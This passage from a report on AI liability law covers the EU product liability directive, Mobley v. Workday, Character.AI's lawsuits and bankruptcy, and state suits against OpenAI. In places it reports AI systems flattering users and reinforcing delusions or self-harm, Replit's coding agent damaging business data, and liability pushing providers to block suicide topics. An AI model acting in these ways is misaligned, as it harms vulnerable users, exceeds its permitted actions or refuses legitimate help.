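The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends strict liability to software. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a phone or a distant server, and an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity.

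A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from software or an update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a provider that can update its model remains liable for the model's defects. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. These rules largely close the gap that Matthias described, though only for compensation and not for blame.

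A hypothetical claim shows how the rules work together. In March 2027 a German company launches an app that suggests insulin doses to people with diabetes, using a prediction model supplied by a Canadian firm. In September 2030 an update makes the app suggest too much insulin after exercise. A month later a retired teacher in Lyon goes for a long walk, takes the suggested dose, faints and breaks her hip.

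1. Damage: a broken hip is personal injury. She can claim her medical costs and lost income, and French law decides whether she can also claim for pain.
2. Evidence: her dose history and hospital records make the claim plausible, so the court can order the company to disclose its relevant tests in a form she can understand. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app is defective.
3. Defect: the question is whether the app was as safe as the public is entitled to expect. A warning to check every dose with a doctor does not make an unsafe app safe. If proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, she has to show only that a defect is likely, and she need not explain how the model works.
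4. Causation: fainting is typical of too much insulin, so once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her fall. The company may answer that she entered the wrong meal, and the court may reduce her award if she was partly at fault.
5. Defendants: she can sue the German company, the Canadian firm if its model was defective, or both, and either may have to pay the whole sum. If the Canadian firm is hard to reach, she may be able to sue its importer or representative in the EU. A contract between the companies cannot limit what they owe her.
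6. Time: she has three years from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. If she first learns of the faulty update from a newspaper in 2032, she can probably sue until 2035.

The company has one more defence, which makes foresight relevant even though liability is strict. It is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. The defence would probably fail here, because a test on people who exercise would have revealed the problem. The relevant period includes the time the product remains under the company's control, so a company has reason to keep looking for defects after release. Member states may abolish this defence for certain products.

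The right to compensation also expires ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. An update starts a new ten-year period only if it substantially modifies the product. The ten years can end before anyone finds the fault. Suppose a system starts to harm people in its third year, and investigators have a 10 per cent chance of finding the fault in each of the seven remaining years. The chance that the right expires before they find it is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent.

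The directive also drops a €500 threshold for property damage, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). This helps when a fault causes small losses to many people. An update does not by itself prove the previous version was defective, so a provider can withdraw a bad model, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update, without conceding a claim.

No court has yet applied these rules, and they bind companies only through national laws. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had passed such a law by June 2026, while ten other countries had published drafts. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft.

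Britain may follow the EU in reforming product liability law. The Law Commission's *Product liability* opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI systems as products, with a final report due in late 2027. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) describes an unusual proposal for cases that are exceptionally hard to prove, under which the defendant could either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50 per cent, or try to rebut a presumption that the product was defective. Half of the damages may be fair when neither side can prove its case, but the choice concerns only the defect, so the 12 depressed patients would still have to prove that the defect caused their harm.

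### Harms the directive leaves out

The directive compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use for work. Privacy breaches, discrimination and purely financial losses do not give rise to a claim by themselves. The difference is clearest if we imagine that the directive had covered some well-known failures:

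| Case | Main damage | Could the victim claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car in Tempe | Death | Yes, through the victim's family |
| Epic's sepsis model | Injury after a missed warning | Yes, but the patient would have to show that an alert would have led to earlier treatment |
| Robodebt | Money | Not for the money alone |
| pymetrics' hiring models | Lost chances of a job, possible discrimination | No |
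| Replit's coding agent | Business data, later recovered | No |

The new rules do not cover the cleaner's stopped payment, because it is a financial loss. If the stress made her ill and a doctor certified it, that would count as an injury. She would still have to persuade a court that a mistaken score made the software unsafe, and "unsafe" does not describe that kind of mistake very well. The model is also four years old, so the old rules would apply unless a later change had substantially modified it.

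The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped people harmed by AI systems by making fault-based claims under national law easier to prove. Courts could have ordered providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and in some cases could have presumed that a proven fault had caused the harm. Claimants would still have needed a right to compensation under national law.

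The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Euronews (2025) reported that some lawmakers and member states objected, but the Commission confirmed its decision that July. The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

Critics of the proposal thought it duplicated existing law. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that the Parliament's committee on the internal market called it premature and unnecessary. Industry representatives argued that the product directive already dealt with liability, according to Digital Watch's *EU delays AI liability directive due to stalled negotiations*. The law firm Reed Smith agreed in *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg* that the product directive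 and ordinary civil law should be enough. Peter Craddock, a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, said that victims of discrimination can still sue under national law and that outcomes do not usually differ much between countries.

Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, blamed industry lobbying for the withdrawal. He told IAPP that the AI Act tries to prevent harm, while liability deals with harm that has already happened. Cristina Frattone argues in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses, because the proposal mainly offered claimants procedural help. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says it is now unclear whether claimants can get the documents they need, because the AI Act gives access only to public authorities.

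The duplication argument holds for broken hips but not for the cleaner, because the product directive excludes the losses for which she needs help. But the withdrawn proposal also had a serious flaw. According to the Verfassungsblog article, it was not meant to cover harm from a human assessment when the AI only gave information or advice. The cleaner might have benefited if software stopped her payment, but she might not have if a caseworker stopped it after reading a misleading AI summary, even though people often defer to such advice.

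*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament, went further and judged the original proposal worse than no law, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025). The study recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible. Someone like the cleaner would then know whom to sue, but that would do her little good unless the law also compensated financial losses.

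### Can a vendor answer for employers' decisions?

US courts are working out how older laws apply to AI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the question is whether a software vendor can be liable when employers that use its tools reject applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Every employer he applied to through the software rejected him.

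Federal law on job discrimination covers employers, employment agencies and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she said it could be an agent, because employers had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants, as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. On this reasoning, whether a software maker is an agent depends on the task the employer delegated to it, so the maker of a spreadsheet in which a recruiter sorts names would presumably not be one.

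In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she held that the central question was whether the system had a disparate impact on older applicants, meaning that it disadvantaged them more than others, whatever anyone intended. The applicants could all use the same evidence to answer that question, even though Workday's customers use its recommendations differently. Scale helps claimants here because people affected by the same system can share the cost of proving what it does.

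Workday then argued that federal age law protects existing employees, but not applicants, from disparate impact. Judge Lin rejected this in 2026, HR Dive reports. On 22 June she also let claims under California law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that the claimants had adequately alleged a link to the state because Workday designs, develops and operates its tools there. The place where a tool was designed can therefore help connect an applicant's claim to a state's law. In July Judge Lin refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. These rulings decide only which claims can proceed, and no court has found that the software discriminated against anyone.

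### Is a chatbot a product?

Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company had failed to offer help or tell his parents when he expressed suicidal thoughts. She also claimed that it had released an untested product it knew was likely to be dangerous, according to Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?*.

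Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case because the American constitution protects speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than ideas or expressions in the conversations. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

The distinction between design and expression is easiest to apply to features such as age checks, which work the same way whatever a character writes. It is much harder to apply to a model's tone. If training makes a chatbot declare its love to a lonely teenager, the declaration is expression, but it also results from a design decision. European courts may face the same difficulty, because the product directive covers software but excludes information such as the content of an e-book.

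Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits from several families, including Sewell's, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused his death. The judge's ruling can guide other courts but does not bind them.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had filed the first such suit in June.

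Eight US states have sued OpenAI under consumer protection law and for public nuisance, a wrong against the health or safety of a whole community, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). They allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and designed it to be agreeable and engaging, which led it to reinforce delusions and encourage users to harm themselves or others. The states want damages, penalties and changes to how ChatGPT works. They also ask the courts to stop OpenAI from building self-improving AI until the company can guarantee that such systems will respect human values.

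OpenAI answered that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections for different ages, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established the allegations. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still called them allegations on 4 December.

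Suits of this kind can avoid part of the causation problem. A state that seeks penalties for misleading claims generally doesn't have to prove which user became ill because of them. It also has investigators and more money than most families. But a penalty goes to the state unless a court or a settlement directs it elsewhere, and a ruling about advertising might change OpenAI's promises more than its products. The nuisance claim addresses the design more directly but is less certain to succeed. States used the same theory against opioid makers with mixed results, and Oklahoma's highest court rejected it in 2021.

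### Does wide liability do more harm than good?

A company that pays for every harm but earns only part of the benefit may withdraw a product that does more good than harm. In the 1980s, for example, several American manufacturers stopped making a whooping-cough vaccine after many lawsuits, and officials feared shortages. Similarly, if a chatbot provider has to pay whenever a conversation about suicide ends badly, but earns nothing extra when one saves a life, it has a reason to block the subject.

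The European directive limits this danger. Companies pay only if a product is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and they can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect. A manufacturer that uses a small firm's software can also agree not to recover the compensation from that firm. Fear of liability can also encourage the use of AI, since the UK taskforce thinks professionals may sometimes be negligent if they fail to use it.

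Supporters of liability also expect it to increase demand. Kai Zenner, who works for Voss, argues in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that people will trust AI more, and buy more of it, if they have a clear route to redress. That is plausible for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, but less so for the cleaner, who never chose the software. Neither claim has much evidence yet. The Verfassungsblog article reports criticism that the withdrawn directive lacked an empirical foundation, and that criticism applies equally to confident forecasts of lost innovation.

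### When the maker cannot pay

People who win compensation can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. On 12 October 2026, it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or sale. It estimated its assets and its liabilities at $50–100 million each, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*.

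Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that Character.ai agreed to license some of its intellectual property to Disney for $20 million before filing for bankruptcy. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. If both deals closed and provided all the money available, and liabilities were $75 million, creditors would get an average of about 69 cents on the dollar before legal costs. People with injury claims could get less, because secured lenders are paid first.

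Several families had settled nine months earlier, and Google, which can easily pay, was part of those settlements. Someone who discovers a harm now is in a weaker position, because bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits against the company and a buyer may take over the platform without its old debts. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the planned sale of users' chats, which covered more than 2.1 million accounts registered to minors. The company has since said it will not transfer those accounts or their data.

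A company's limited funds also weaken its incentive to take care. A company worth $50 million that risks causing $500 million of harm can lose at most a tenth of what its victims would lose. A small company whose product reaches millions of people can easily be in that position.

Compulsory liability insurance would provide money for victims, and insurers could charge more for systems that haven't been properly tested. The European Parliament called for compulsory insurance and compensation mechanisms in a 2017 resolution on robotics, according to CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*. But shared models are hard to insure. An insurer might cover 1,000 benefits offices, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a £1 million claim. If the offices fail independently, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year, and £20 million will cover them in all but about one year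 in 600. If the offices all use one model that fails everywhere at once, the average cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the other, which few insurers could survive.

*Law Proofing the Future* favours insurance that people buy for themselves, as many do for car accidents and medical bills. It would pay out without a dispute over fault. But designers would then have less reason to prevent the harm, and someone who depends on housing benefit is unlikely to have bought insurance against losing it.

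A compensation fund could pay when the maker is insolvent or nobody is liable. The product directive allows countries to set one up, preferably without public money. The United States created such a fund for vaccines in 1986 after a wave of lawsuits. It pays for certain injuries without proof of fault and is financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. An AI fund would cost each user little because there are so many users. A levy of one cent a month on 1.2 billion users would raise $144 million a year. The rate should depend on each provider's record, because a flat levy would not reward safer companies. The fund would also need rules for whom to pay. The vaccine programme publishes a list of injuries and the period after a dose in which each must appear, but nobody has drawn up a similar list for chatbots or benefits software.
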